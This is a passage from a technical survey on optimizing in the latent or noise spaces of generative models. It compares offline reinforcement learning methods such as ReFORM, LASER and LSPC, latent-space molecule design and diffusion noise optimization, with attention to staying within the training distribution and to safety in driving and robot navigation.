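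The form of the noise generator mattered too. A network that outputs a single latent for each state did worse, as did a squashed Gaussian and a flow squashed with tanh. Zhang and colleagues attribute the tanh flow's worse performance to gradients that vanish near the edge, and Im and colleagues' policy may have had the same problem in its box.

These results are all scores, and the closest thing to a direct check is a toy problem with two action dimensions, in which the critic's value rises towards two opposite corners. In plots of the sampled actions, ReFORM reached both corners inside the imitation policy's estimated support, DSRL settled on one corner and stayed well away from the edge, and FQL left the support. The plotted boundary is the imitation policy's, so the plots illustrate Theorem 2 but don't test how well the decoder fits the data.

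### A false peak inside the ball

The critic can still be wrong about noise that stays inside the ball. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, shows this with a small navigation task. Agents start in two areas at the bottom of a map and have to get around walls to a target at the top. Each action is a two-dimensional velocity, and an agent that would move into a wall stays where it is.

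They first trained a flow policy to maximize the critic's value, with its latents squashed into the ball. The bound held at every step, but the agents on the left moved up to a wall and got stuck there.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the critic at the state just before the wall. The policy had become almost deterministic, and its actions clustered at the peak of the critic's estimates. The optimizer had correctly found the highest estimate, but the peak was an error in the critic and corresponded to no real advantage.

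A second policy, which had no support constraint, also failed. It produced out-of-distribution actions, for which the critic's values were unreliable. The two failures look alike but need different remedies. A tighter bound can exclude actions that the decoder should never produce, but it can exclude an overrated in-distribution action only by also excluding the good actions nearby.

Errors of the second kind are hard to avoid because being in the support is a much weaker condition than having data nearby. On most of the clean manipulation tasks, LASER chooses five actions at a time, or 25 numbers in total. A robot rarely visits the same state twice, so most points in the supported region of this 25-dimensional space have no recorded action close by, and the critic has to interpolate.

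The experiment doesn't fully separate the two kinds of error, though. The bound ensures only that the decoder could produce the action at the false peak. *LASER* explicitly assumes that the decoder's outputs lie within the behaviour policy's support.

### Rewarding spread

Zhang and colleagues first tried a standard remedy, adding random noise to the next action when computing the critic's training targets. This smoothed the critic and removed the false peak, but the policy remained nearly deterministic and still performed poorly.

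LASER instead adds the policy's entropy, weighted by α, to the objective that training maximizes. Entropy measures how widely the latents are spread. In the navigation task, a policy trained this way sampled more varied actions, the critic became smoother without added noise, and the agents got around the wall. The two improvements support each other, because a policy that spreads its choices passes an average error back to earlier states instead of the full error of one overrated action.

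For a fixed critic and decoder, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best latent distribution is

$$\pi^*(z|s) \;\propto\; u(z)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,z)/\alpha\big)$$

where u is the uniform distribution on the ball and Q(s, z) is the critic's value for the action that z decodes to. A region's share of the policy thus depends on its size as well as its height.

Suppose a false peak with value 1 fills 0.1% of the ball, a truly good region with value 0.8 fills 10%, and everywhere else has value 0. A policy that maximizes value alone always picks the false peak. With α = 0.1, the weights are

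$$0.001\,e^{10} \approx 22, \qquad 0.1\,e^{8} \approx 298, \qquad 0.899$$

so the good region receives 93% of the choices and the false peak 7%. With α = 0.02, the peak receives more than 99%. Entropy therefore protects against errors that are narrow and not too high. It gives no protection against a broad overestimate, which counts as a large good region.

### The KL penalty returns

On the project page for ReFORM, Zhang and colleagues tell readers: "You no longer need to tune regularization weights!" LASER brings one back. Their proof begins by rewriting the entropy of a latent policy on the ball as

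$$H(\pi) = \ln(\text{volume of the ball}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)$$

The volume is constant, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing KL divergence from u. In LASER's normal setup, u is also the noise the decoder trains on. The entropy term therefore penalizes KL divergence from the latent prior, much as SPiRL penalizes divergence from its skill prior, and the rare-event bound applies again.

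Because the critic's value depends only on the action, decoding the ideal policy gives an action distribution that is the imitation policy multiplied by exp(Q/α). Nahim and colleagues give a solution of the same form for offline learning with a KL penalty towards the behaviour policy, except that theirs has the behaviour policy where this one has the imitation policy.

*LASER* nevertheless presents entropy as separate from closeness to the behaviour policy. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder on non-uniform noise while still measuring entropy against the uniform distribution, so that the two penalties differed. Final success was similar, but they tried only one task.

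The formula also gives some probability to every latent in the ball, including those that decode to a bridge. A bridge becomes rare only if the critic rates it below the alternatives. The deployed policy is continuous at each stage from the starting noise to the action, so if it uses two separate clusters in one state, it must also produce some actions between them, though perhaps very few.

The output of ReFORM's noise generator can jump because of how its correction works. Suppose a point 0.6 from the centre of a ball of radius 1 is moving straight outwards. A step of 0.39 takes it to 0.99. A step of 0.41 would take it to 1.01, outside the ball, so the correction removes the whole step and leaves the point at 0.6. Zhang and colleagues call this static flow. On the two-cube tasks, between 97% and 99% of ReFORM's proposed steps would have left the ball without correction. The optimizer was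 evidently still pushing towards longer latents, as it had under Im and colleagues' Gaussian prior, but the correction kept them inside the ball. The correction also stopped points at varied distances from the centre, which kept the noise from collapsing to a single value. Zhang and colleagues think this explains part of ReFORM's success.

### LASER on the same 40 combinations

Zhang and colleagues ran LASER on the same environments and datasets, with one value of α for every task. They also retrained the earlier methods, giving each one eight critics, where ReFORM had originally used two. QAM, a new rival, applies a KL penalty towards an imitation policy that starts from Gaussian noise. The average success rates are:

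| Method | All 40 | Noisy ant maze (5) | Other 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | 83% | 93% | 82% |
| ReFORM | 72% | 91% | 69% |
| DSRL | 67% | 0% | 77% |
| QAM | 65% | 0% | 74% |
| FQL | 63% | 95% | 59% |

ReFORM's lead over DSRL comes entirely from the noisy ant maze. On the other 35 combinations, DSRL was 8 points ahead. DSRL also succeeded 84% of the time on the noisy one-cube tasks, where it had done badly in the first comparison with the same limit on the noise. Some of its apparent sensitivity to the limit may therefore have come from a weaker critic in that comparison. DSRL still failed completely in the noisy ant maze, and its limit of 1.25, which was tuned on an expert's recordings, may well be the cause.

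QAM's ideal policy has the same form as LASER's, but the two were 19 points apart on average. The difference must come from the strength of the penalty, the range of the noise and the details of training.

A narrower test isolates the entropy term better. On the cube tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared LASER with a version that searched the same ball without it:

| Recordings | No entropy term | ReFORM | LASER |
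|---|---|---|---|
| One cube, clean | 68% | 93% | 98% |
| One cube, noisy | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Two cubes, clean | 51% | 65% | 77% |
| Two cubes, noisy | 43% | 32% | 67% |

Neither LASER nor the version without entropy can leave the ball, so the support constraint can't explain the gap between them. The optimizer may explain part of it. LASER trains its flow by adjoint matching, which computes a target velocity for each step and fits the flow to it, while the other version sends gradients back through all the steps. When Zhang and colleagues kept the entropy term but sent gradients back through all the steps, on one two-cube task, learning was less stable and 3.6 times slower. Compared with having no entropy term, ReFORM's accidental spread helped in three of the four groups and hurt in the last.

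Success still depends on the weight. On the same two-cube task with clean recordings, success was 89% at LASER's usual setting of 1/α = 10, but 50% at 3 and 30% at 30. With noisy recordings, a setting of 30 still gave 83%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied data leave fewer false peaks in the critic. One setting may suit so many tasks partly because LASER divides the critic's gradients by their average size, which removes differences in reward scale. This division also means that α is not in units of reward, so the shares in the worked example describe the ideal formula, not the trained policy.

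*LASER* repeats ReFORM's warning that the method inherits the decoder's errors, and suggests diagnosing them as future work. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured something related for another kind of offline method, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the critic's values for unrecorded actions. It trained policies this way and counted the share of sampled actions that fell outside a reference region based on behaviour cloning. As the conservative penalty grew, that share fell at first and success rose. But the penalty that kept the most actions inside the region did not give the highest success.

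## Searching latent spaces for molecules and images

There is no exact test of whether a robot's action lies within its training data, but for molecules there is a partial one. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of text in a format called SMILES, and software can check whether the string describes a possible molecule. For example, C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms, while C1CCCCC2 is invalid because the ring that opens with 1 never closes. If every training string is valid, an invalid output is certainly unlike the data, though a valid output may be unlike it too.

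### How often the search leaves the valid region

Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, introduced the method that later work tries to repair:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on 250,000 drug-like molecules, with 196 latent dimensions.
2. Train a second network at the same time to predict a molecule's properties from its latent.
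3. Fit a model of the desired score to the latents of about 2,000 molecules, and search for latents where the predicted score is high.
4. Decode those latents and discard any invalid strings.

The researchers chose a variational autoencoder because a plain one can leave large "dead areas" that decode to invalid strings. They expected the added noise and the KL penalty to fill these areas, but this only partly worked. Because the decoder samples characters from its predicted probabilities, they decoded each of 5,000 random latents up to 1,000 times. Only 73.9% ever produced a valid molecule. A latent with a 1 in 200 chance of producing a valid molecule would fail 1,000 times in a row less than 1% of the time, so about a quarter of the random latents almost never decoded to a valid molecule, even before any optimizer had chosen among them.

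Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2019) found in *Constrained Bayesian optimization for automatic chemical design using variational autoencoders* that optimization makes this worse. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a model to the scores found so far and next tries the latents most likely to improve on them. They decoded several groups of latents 500 times each. The decoded molecules were valid less often as they added more noise to the latents of training molecules, and least often for the latents the optimizer had chosen.

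Over five full runs, between 12% and 51% of the optimizer's molecules were valid. These figures overstate its success because, far from the training data, the decoder often produced methane, which SMILES writes as the single letter C. Fewer than 5% of the latents decoded to molecules that Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato call realistic, meaning valid strings of more than about five characters.

To fix this, they trained a classifier to predict whether a latent will decode to a realistic molecule. The positive examples were latents of training molecules that decoded well, and the negative examples came from uniform draws over the search box. The classifier therefore learned roughly where the encoder had placed the data, which can't be determined from the prior alone. With its prediction as a constraint on the search, 86% to 97% of the molecules were valid, and more than 80% of the latents gave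 realistic molecules. The best score in each run also rose, from 1.5–2.8 to 3.6–4.0.

The number of different new molecules rose much less, because the constrained search often found the same ones again. Of the new molecules, 35.7% passed a set of filters that reject features drug chemists avoid, up from 6.6%. So although nearly all of the constrained search's output was valid, almost two thirds of its new molecules were still poor candidates.

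### Limiting the prior density or the decoder's uncertainty

Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, compared a limit based on the prior with one based on the decoder. The prior limit rejects latents with low density under the standard normal. The decoder limit rejects latents on which many slightly different versions of the decoder disagree. They made these versions by randomly switching off parts of the network. If version m assigns probabilities p_m to the possible output strings, the disagreement is

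$$H\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big)-\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

where H is entropy. This is zero when all M versions agree, even if they all spread their probability over many strings.

The shares of valid outputs were:

| Search | No limit | Prior limit | Decoder limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, Bayesian optimization, bound 5 | 22% | 30% | 33% |
| Molecules, Bayesian optimization, bound 10 | 1% | 3% | 11% |
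| Molecules, Bayesian optimization, bound 15 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Molecules, gradient ascent | 4% | 57% | 22% |
| Arithmetic expressions, Bayesian optimization | 77% | 76% | 98% |
| Arithmetic expressions, gradient ascent | 60% | 63% | 98% |

The prior limit barely helped with molecules in the wide boxes but gave by far the best validity under gradient ascent, probably because the two searches applied it differently. Bayesian optimization proposed 20 latents at a time and took the best one that met the limit, or the one closest to meeting it if none did. A random point in a box that reaches 15 in each direction is about 8.7 times as far from the centre as a typical prior draw, so the proposals may seldom have included one that met the limit. Gradient ascent started from encoded training molecules and refused any step that broke the limit. The poor results in the wide boxes are therefore weak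 evidence against staying near the prior, because the search may rarely have stayed there.

For arithmetic expressions, the prior limit only reduced the share that were invalid under gradient ascent from 40% to 37%, while the decoder limit removed nearly all the invalid ones. The invalid regions evidently lay inside the area that the prior limit allowed.

Ronen, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES*, derived another score from the decoder. If J is the matrix of the decoder's slopes at a latent z, and each latent has its own output, the log density of the decoded output is

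$$\ln p(z)-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det(J^{\top}J)$$

The second term is low where the decoder stretches the latent space, and this stretching is similar to the steepness that Tanielian and colleagues used to discard images. Ronen and colleagues dropped the prior term, ln p(z), because its contribution was negligible in every decoder they studied, so a penalty on the latent's prior density would have controlled only a minor part of the output's density. In 19 of 30 optimization tasks, using their score as a constraint gave the best average result or one within a standard deviation of it. They warn against relying on the score when the decoder fits the data poorly.

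### When every output is valid

Some decoders always produce valid molecules. The junction tree autoencoder assembles molecules from valid pieces, and every string in the text format SELFIES represents a valid molecule. These designs prevent syntax errors, but the latent space still has dead areas, where the decoder produces odd molecules instead of broken strings.

Notin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a junction tree model. The score rewarded molecules that dissolve more readily in oil than in water, and penalized large rings and difficult synthesis. They then applied filters for compounds that are unstable, reactive or hard to make.

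| Limit | Average score of the best ten | Share of those passing the filters | Average score of the best ten that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Prior density | 2.5 | 82% | 2.0 |
| Decoder uncertainty | 6.0 | 89% | 5.3 |

All of these molecules were valid, but without a limit almost all of the highest-scoring ones were useless. Staying near the prior largely solved that problem, which is good evidence that a latent limit is protective, but it also removed most of the gain in score. The decoder limit let the search go further while keeping quality about as high.

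The score is a poor goal for drug design. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato point out that chemists want oil solubility within a certain range, not as high as possible. So a search can find high-scoring molecules that no chemist would want, even if the decoder works perfectly.

### Retraining the decoder during the search

Keeping the search close to the prior can also exclude better molecules. Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020) argue in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* that training fills the region near the prior with molecules like those in the dataset, most of which score badly. A molecule much better than any in the data may have no latent in that region, so even a perfect search there would not find it.

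They therefore retrained the decoder as the search went on, with the new molecules added to the data and each molecule weighted by

$$\frac{1}{kN+\text{rank}}$$

where N is the number of molecules and the best has rank 0. With k = 0.001 and N = 250,000, the best molecule counts about 500 times as much as the median one. If a round of search finds 50 molecules better than all the rest, they make up 0.02% of the data but receive 2.6% of the weight.

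Tripp and colleagues reached a best score of 27.84 after 500 evaluations. The highest score they knew of from earlier machine-learning methods was 11.84, after about 5,000 evaluations. Their junction tree decoder produces only valid molecules, so the result is not evidence about validity, and they did not apply quality filters. Notin and colleagues' unlimited search reached a top score of 23.7 with the same kind of decoder, but hardly any of its best molecules passed such filters. Tripp and colleagues' top molecule may well fail them too.

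Retraining also changes what counts as in distribution. This method adds the optimizer's discoveries to the training data, whereas *LAPO* only reweighted recorded actions. After several rounds, a latent near the prior may decode to something that resembles those discoveries but is unlike anything in the original dataset.

### Sampling instead of maximizing

Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, object to searching a box because typical latents lie in a thin shell that a box can't isolate. For one model with 128 latent dimensions, they found that 95% of a sample of training molecules fell within a shell only 0.06 thick. The middle 95% of prior draws fill a shell about 2.8 thick, and at most about 3% of prior draws can land in a shell as thin as the molecules'. Part of the difference may come from leaving out the encoder's noise, but the measurement suggests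 that a latent of typical length can still be far from any encoded molecule.

Their method, COWBOYS, trains its score model on the molecules' structure instead of their latents. It then draws latents from the distribution

$$p(z)\times P(\text{the molecule from } z \text{ beats the best so far})$$

where p(z) is the prior and the score model supplies the probability. As with the ideal policy in *LASER*, a tiny region with an overestimated score attracts few draws.

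If the score model were always certain and correct, COWBOYS would move only as far from the prior as the rare-event bound requires to beat the best score so far every time. But that distance grows without limit as the best score rises.

On 25 benchmark tasks with 300 evaluations each, COWBOYS had the highest average score on 19. One exception was plain oil solubility, where it averaged 10.7 and a search along random lines in the latent space averaged 19.5. This may be because the highest values come from extreme molecules that the prior rarely produces, but the random-line search's results varied widely between runs. Moss and colleagues compare scores, not validity or chemical quality, so the benchmarks don't show how much more realistic the molecules were.

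### Images that stop matching their prompt

Researchers also optimize the noise fed to image generators. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) generate an image from random noise with a frozen Stable Diffusion model, then follow the reward's gradient back through all the denoising steps to adjust the noise. They run this optimization separately for each image, adjusting both the starting noise and the noise added at each of 50 denoising steps.

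In one test, the prompt was "black duck" and the reward was the image's average brightness. After 50 gradient steps, the duck was white. In a toy problem, a diffusion model had learned to produce points on a ring, and the reward was highest at a point outside it. After 1,000 steps, every optimized point had left the ring.

Tang and colleagues call this out-of-distribution reward hacking, to distinguish it from cases where a flawed reward favours images that still look normal. Brightness can be measured exactly, so the optimizer was not exploiting a critic's error. It found images that really were brighter, and the generator produced them even though they contradicted the prompt.

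An image of a white duck is ordinary. It is out of distribution only for the prompt "black duck", just as a familiar lifting movement can be wrong when a robot's gripper is empty. A check that compared images with the whole training set could miss this failure.

Learned rewards add their own errors. In an example from *MIRA* (2025), direct noise optimization produced a picture of a fly with a high aesthetic score, but the picture no longer followed the prompt. *MIRA* argues that reward models become unreliable on images unlike those the generator normally produces, and proposes another form of noise optimization to avoid this.

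### Why high density does not make noise typical

Tang and colleagues trace the failures to noise vectors that a normal distribution would almost never produce. A lower limit on density can't detect all of these. The density of a standard normal is highest at the all-zero vector, but in many dimensions random draws almost never land near it. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers, so a typical draw has a length of about 128, and the density at zero is about e⁸¹⁹² times higher than at such a draw. Training on typical draws doesn't prepare a generator for the all-zero vector.

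A check on length would reject the all-zero vector but accept a vector of 16,384 ones, whose length is exactly 128. Tang and colleagues instead divide the noise into m short pieces z₁, …, z_m, usually pairs of numbers, and compute

$$\left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i\right\| \quad\text{and}\quad \left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}-I\right\|$$

where I is the identity matrix. Both are close to zero for ordinary noise. The first detects an average that is too far from zero, and the second detects the wrong spread or a correlation within the pieces. Known inequalities turn each value into an upper limit on the probability that random noise would deviate so much. For the all-zero vector, the second limit is below 10⁻²⁸⁰.

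They repeat both tests after randomly shuffling the numbers, since normal noise is equally likely in any order. During optimization, they multiply the average logarithm of the two limits by a weight and add the result to the reward.

With the brightness reward, this penalty slowed the optimization slightly and, by two automatic measures of text-image match, kept the images closer to their prompts. A slower search does less damage anyway, so it is fairer to compare images with equal reward. Tang and colleagues show two such pairs, a black rabbit and a white chicken, in which the penalized image kept the animal's colour better. With rewards learned from human preferences, the noise took longer to become atypical and the penalty made less difference, though it stopped two other quality scores from falling while the optimizer raised an aesthetic score.

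Because of the shuffling, the penalty averaged over all possible orders depends only on which numbers the vector contains, not their positions. An optimizer could sort ordinary noise from smallest to largest, turning it into a smooth gradient across the image, without changing the penalty. A vector that alternates between 1 and −1 would normally pass the shuffled tests too. The experiments suggest that gradient ascent did disturb the values themselves, so the tests were useful there, but a vector can pass them without being typical noise.

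### Differences between these searches and an agent

The statistical tests need noise vectors with many dimensions. For a 12-dimensional latent, as in the Walker2d experiments, the inequality behind the spread test is too loose to reject even the all-zero vector. The spread test would also accept a vector whose coordinates are all 2 or −2, and the averages test would accept it too if half the coordinates were negative. A simple check on the norm would reject both vectors.

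π0's noise is long enough for the tests, but they could reject noise that works. The average of 32 random numbers is typically about 0.18 from zero, compared with 0.025 for 1,600, so many of the repeated vectors that DSRL used successfully would fail the averages test.

Direct noise optimization also searches more intensively than most of the latent policies described earlier. It can spend 50 or more gradient steps on a single image, while those policies use a trained network that has to produce a latent for each new state immediately, so they have less opportunity to find a tiny bad region. But a policy can repeat its mistake in later states, whereas a bad search for one molecule or image affects only that output.

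Errors also do less harm here. A chemist can discard every invalid string and keep the few good molecules, so even a search with 5% validity may be worthwhile, whereas a robot can't discard an action it has already carried out. The prompt stays the same throughout the image experiments, and the molecule decoder's task doesn't change either, so neither kind of search can reveal the errors that build up as an agent moves into unfamiliar states.

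The decoder-based checks are more promising for robots, because they need neither chemistry software nor a known reward. If recorded actions pass an obstacle on the left or the right, slightly different decoders would probably switch sides at slightly different latents. Near the switch, some would output a path to the left while others output one to the right or straight ahead, and this disagreement would mark the latents to avoid. The check would fail if all the decoders output the path straight ahead at the same latents, a real risk when they are copies of one network with different parts switched off.

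## Whether actions that resemble safe data are safe

A policy's actions can resemble the recorded ones and still be unsafe, because safety depends on what the actions lead to. A decoder that copies its recordings perfectly will also reproduce any dangerous actions they contain.

### A car that follows too closely

Suppose a company records drivers on a main road, all travelling at 20 metres per second. Half stay 40 metres behind the car in front, and half stay 10 metres behind. If the car in front brakes hard, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard loses 20 metres of the gap, so drivers 40 metres behind stop in time but those 10 metres behind crash. But hard braking is rare, so the recordings may contain thousands of close followers and no crash.

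Rewarding a policy for progress gives it some incentive to choose the 10-metre gap, because fewer cars will cut in ahead. Every action the policy takes is common in the data, so a KL penalty or a bound on the latent would do nothing to prevent this choice.

A policy can also combine familiar actions into a sequence unlike any in the data. Suppose each recorded driver changed lane about once every five minutes, when a gap opened. A policy that sees only the current positions of the cars could change lane at every gap. Each change would match a recorded action in a similar state, but no recorded driver changed lane that often, and other drivers may not expect it.

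An action unlike those in the data is sometimes the safe one. If no recorded driver braked at full force, a tight limit on the latent could keep the policy from braking that hard when a child runs into the road.

### How safe the recordings are

Recordings of real behaviour also contain dangerous situations. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) trained policies on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait and tested them in the most congested fifth of the scenarios. They counted a close encounter whenever one ship came within 555 metres of another.

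| Who steers | Average distance from the captain's path | Close-encounter rate | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 0 m | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL (their own method) | 52 m | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 87 m | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 252 m | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC | 371 m | 11% | 0% |

Policies that strayed further from the recorded paths had fewer close encounters, but those that strayed furthest seldom reached their destinations. The encounter count also covers only other ships, so a policy could lower it by leaving the traffic lanes.

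The LSPC in this table comes from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which uses a public benchmark of simulated driving, running and navigation tasks. Unsafe events such as collisions or speeding add to an episode's cost, and each task has a limit on the average cost per episode. Almost all the datasets mix safe and unsafe episodes. On the 19 tasks outside the driving simulator, a policy that only imitated the recordings had an average cost of about 3.4 times the limit.

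A policy trained only on safe data can still be unsafe. In the results that Koirala and colleagues list, imitating only the episodes that stayed within the limit lowered the average cost to between 0.51 and 0.82 times the limit, depending on the group of tasks. But the policy still exceeded the limit on 4 of 28 tasks, and on one driving task it reached 3.25 times the limit. One likely reason is that small deviations lead to states the safe episodes never visited. Another is that episodes are selected by their outcome, so the training data includes episodes in which the agent followed another car closely and stayed within the limit by luck.

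### Weighting the decoder towards safe actions

LSPC keeps all the episodes but makes the decoder learn more from the safer actions:

1. Train a reward critic and a cost critic, using only recorded actions in their training targets.
2. Train a conditional variational autoencoder on the recorded actions, with each action weighted by

$$\exp\!\big(\lambda\,(V^c(s)-Q^c(s,a))\big)$$

3. Train a second encoder, which sees only the state, to choose latents for the trained decoder. It learns to make the decoder reproduce recorded actions that earned a high reward.

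Here V^c(s) is the estimated future cost in the state, Q^c(s, a) is the estimated future cost after the action, and λ is 2. In the driving example, suppose close following has a future cost 0.5 above V^c(s) and keeping a distance has a future cost 0.5 below it. The weights are then 0.37 and 2.72, so close following falls from 50% of the data to 12% of the weighted data, but an optimizer can still choose it. For the driving tasks, Koirala and colleagues go further and give zero weight to steps whose cost value exceeds a small threshold. Neither method can discourage close following if the recordings contain no crashes and nobody assigned a cost to it, because the cost critic then has no cost to learn from.

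The second encoder must keep each of its 32 latent dimensions within ±0.25, or within ±0.6 on most tasks in one of the three groups. Koirala and colleagues call this a high-probability region of the prior. Its density is high, but fewer than 1 in 10²² draws from the prior fall within the ±0.25 limits. Points within those limits are at most 1.4 from the prior's centre, while a typical draw is 5.7 away, so the policy can use only a small part of what the decoder learned.

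Koirala and colleagues also swapped the two roles, training the decoder to favour high reward and the second encoder to lower the cost. With a tight box, the encoder could not learn to lower the cost effectively. With a looser box, it did better but earned less reward. The experiment shows that the box restricts a policy to whatever the decoder has learned, whether or not it is safe, so in LSPC the safety has to come from the weights.

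They also compared latents drawn at random from the box with latents chosen for reward. With a smaller λ, the random latents still gave safe policies, but the chosen ones incurred higher costs. They suggest the reward-seeking policy may be "exploiting inaccuracies in the action mappings" of the decoder.

### What the cost bound requires

By their Theorem 2, the policy's discounted cost can exceed its limit by at most

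$$\sqrt{2}\;C_m\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

C_m is the largest possible cost of one step. The theorem assumes that the trained policy is within ε₁ nats of the safe policy defined by the decoder and its prior, and that this safe policy is within ε₂ nats of the best policy that satisfies the limit.

With their discount factor of 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the rest of the bound by 10,000. If both divergences are 0.01 nats, the bound allows an excess of about 2,800 C_m, but a policy that incurred the maximum cost at every step forever would have a discounted total of 100 C_m. If the two divergences are equal, each must be below about 0.0000125 nats for the bound to rule anything out.

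The box does not ensure that the first divergence is small. By the rare-event formula, a policy that always stays in the smaller box is at least 52 nats from the prior in latent space. The divergence between the decoded actions may be far smaller, but training doesn't control it. According to another theorem, the excess cost shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but the proof assumes that the learned policy already matches the best safe policy on every recorded state.

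### Costs in the original tests and in later ones

The measured results are more encouraging than the theory. Each cell gives the average reward, on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns for the task, and then the average cost as a multiple of the limit:

| Method | Driving (9 tasks) | Safety Gymnasium (11) | Bullet Safety Gym (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC, latents chosen for reward | 0.72, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.27 | 0.54, 0.20 |
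| LSPC, random latents | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.04 |
| FISOR, a diffusion policy with a learned hazard estimate | 0.36, 0.08 | 0.30, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.03 |
| CDT, a model prompted with a target reward and cost | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.85 | 0.68, 1.04 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.38, 0.51 | 0.52, 0.82 |

The reward-seeking version of LSPC stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks. The version with random latents, which is meant to be more cautious, reached 1.28 times the limit on a Walker2d task.

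Two other groups later ran LSPC and found higher costs. Brahmanage and Kumar followed the same standard protocol and measured average costs of 1.24 times the limit on the driving tasks, 1.10 times on Safety Gymnasium and 1.01 times on Bullet Safety Gym. LSPC exceeded the limit on 7 of the 9 driving tasks.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested LSPC under stricter limits. LSPC averaged 1.22, 1.29 and 0.32 times the limit on the three groups of tasks and exceeded it on 11 of 26 tasks. The stricter limits explain much of the increase on the driving tasks, where they would raise the original result of 0.29 to about 0.99. LSPC was still far safer than plain imitation, which averaged 3.2, 7.7 and 10.6 times the limit.

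All these figures are averages over episodes, so a policy can pass while some of its episodes go far over the limit.

### A robot learning to walk among pedestrians

A robot can hurt people while it practises, a risk that offline training avoids. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether DSRL's noise steering lets a robot learn new rules in a crowd without getting worse at avoiding people.

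They trained three policies by trial and error in a simulated square with 30 pedestrians. They then trained a diffusion policy on only the successful episodes and froze it. Next, they trained a noise policy for 5,000 episodes in each of four new settings. One was a circle of 15 pedestrians. The other three each had a corridor with five pedestrians and one rule, which was to keep left, keep right or stay within a marked area.

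Success meant reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision. Nagahisa and colleagues plot success relative to that of the frozen policy, without a separate count of collisions, so a drop could mean more collisions or more timeouts.

- **Before adaptation:** the frozen policy set the baseline, and it ignored the walking rules.
- **During adaptation:** success dipped slightly early on in the circle, where the robot also took longer to arrive. In the corridor there was almost no loss.
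- **After adaptation:** the robot followed the rules in the runs shown, and its success was maintained or improved.

Success rates fell much more during training with two other methods, one that added a learned correction to each action and one that retrained the diffusion policy itself. A third method, Policy Decorator, limits the size of the correction. It came close to DSRL, but its results varied more between training runs.

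So the frozen policy reduced harmful exploration but didn't entirely prevent it. The limit on the noise probably contributed little, because each action is a two-dimensional velocity and a range of −3 to 3 in each dimension includes 99.5% of ordinary noise. More of the protection probably came from the frozen policy's training data, which contained only successful episodes. Because the researchers had selected the data that way, familiar actions were nearly the same as safe ones. This was not true of the walking rules, which the robot learned only when breaking them reduced its reward. A car trained on recordings from France would have the same problem in Britain, where traffic drives on the left.

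Nagahisa and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical robot with five virtual pedestrians and 500 practice episodes. DSRL's success again fell only slightly, while Policy Decorator's fell substantially under the keep-left rule. However, Policy Decorator earned more total reward, which illustrates that the frozen policy also restricts what the robot can learn. Nagahisa and colleagues have not yet tested the method among real people.

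### Checking the decoded action

Another approach is to check each action after decoding it. Keswani and colleagues train a hazard critic, which estimates the worst future violation after an action. In each state, their method decodes 16 latents and discards the actions that the critic rates as unsafe. It takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, or the least hazardous action if none remain. The method could reject the 10-metre gap if the recorded costs reveal the danger.

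The method stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. Keswani and colleagues also varied how widely it draws the latents, keeping the filter in place. The costs, as multiples of the limit, were:

| Task | Full prior width | Half width | One tenth | Narrower only near danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching goals | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| Drone running | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.58 |

On two other tasks the cost was zero at every width. So holding the latents nearer the centre of the prior did not reliably make the policy safer, and it made the drone less safe. Perhaps this is because the 16 candidates are then nearly identical, which leaves the filter little to choose from.

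Choosing the best of many candidates magnifies a learned filter's mistakes. Suppose all 16 candidate actions are unsafe and the critic wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions. If its errors are independent, at least one action passes 56% of the time. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that some unsafe actions pass, and they offer no guarantee for individual states.

Other checks detect unfamiliarity and need no examples of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes raising an alarm when the observations are unfamiliar and the generated actions are highly uncertain. Noise steering could weaken the second signal, since a steered policy may produce nearly the same bad action every time. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a score from a flow-based density estimator, with a threshold that changes during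 the task. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) tests whether the camera images are consistent with the preceding images and the commanded action.

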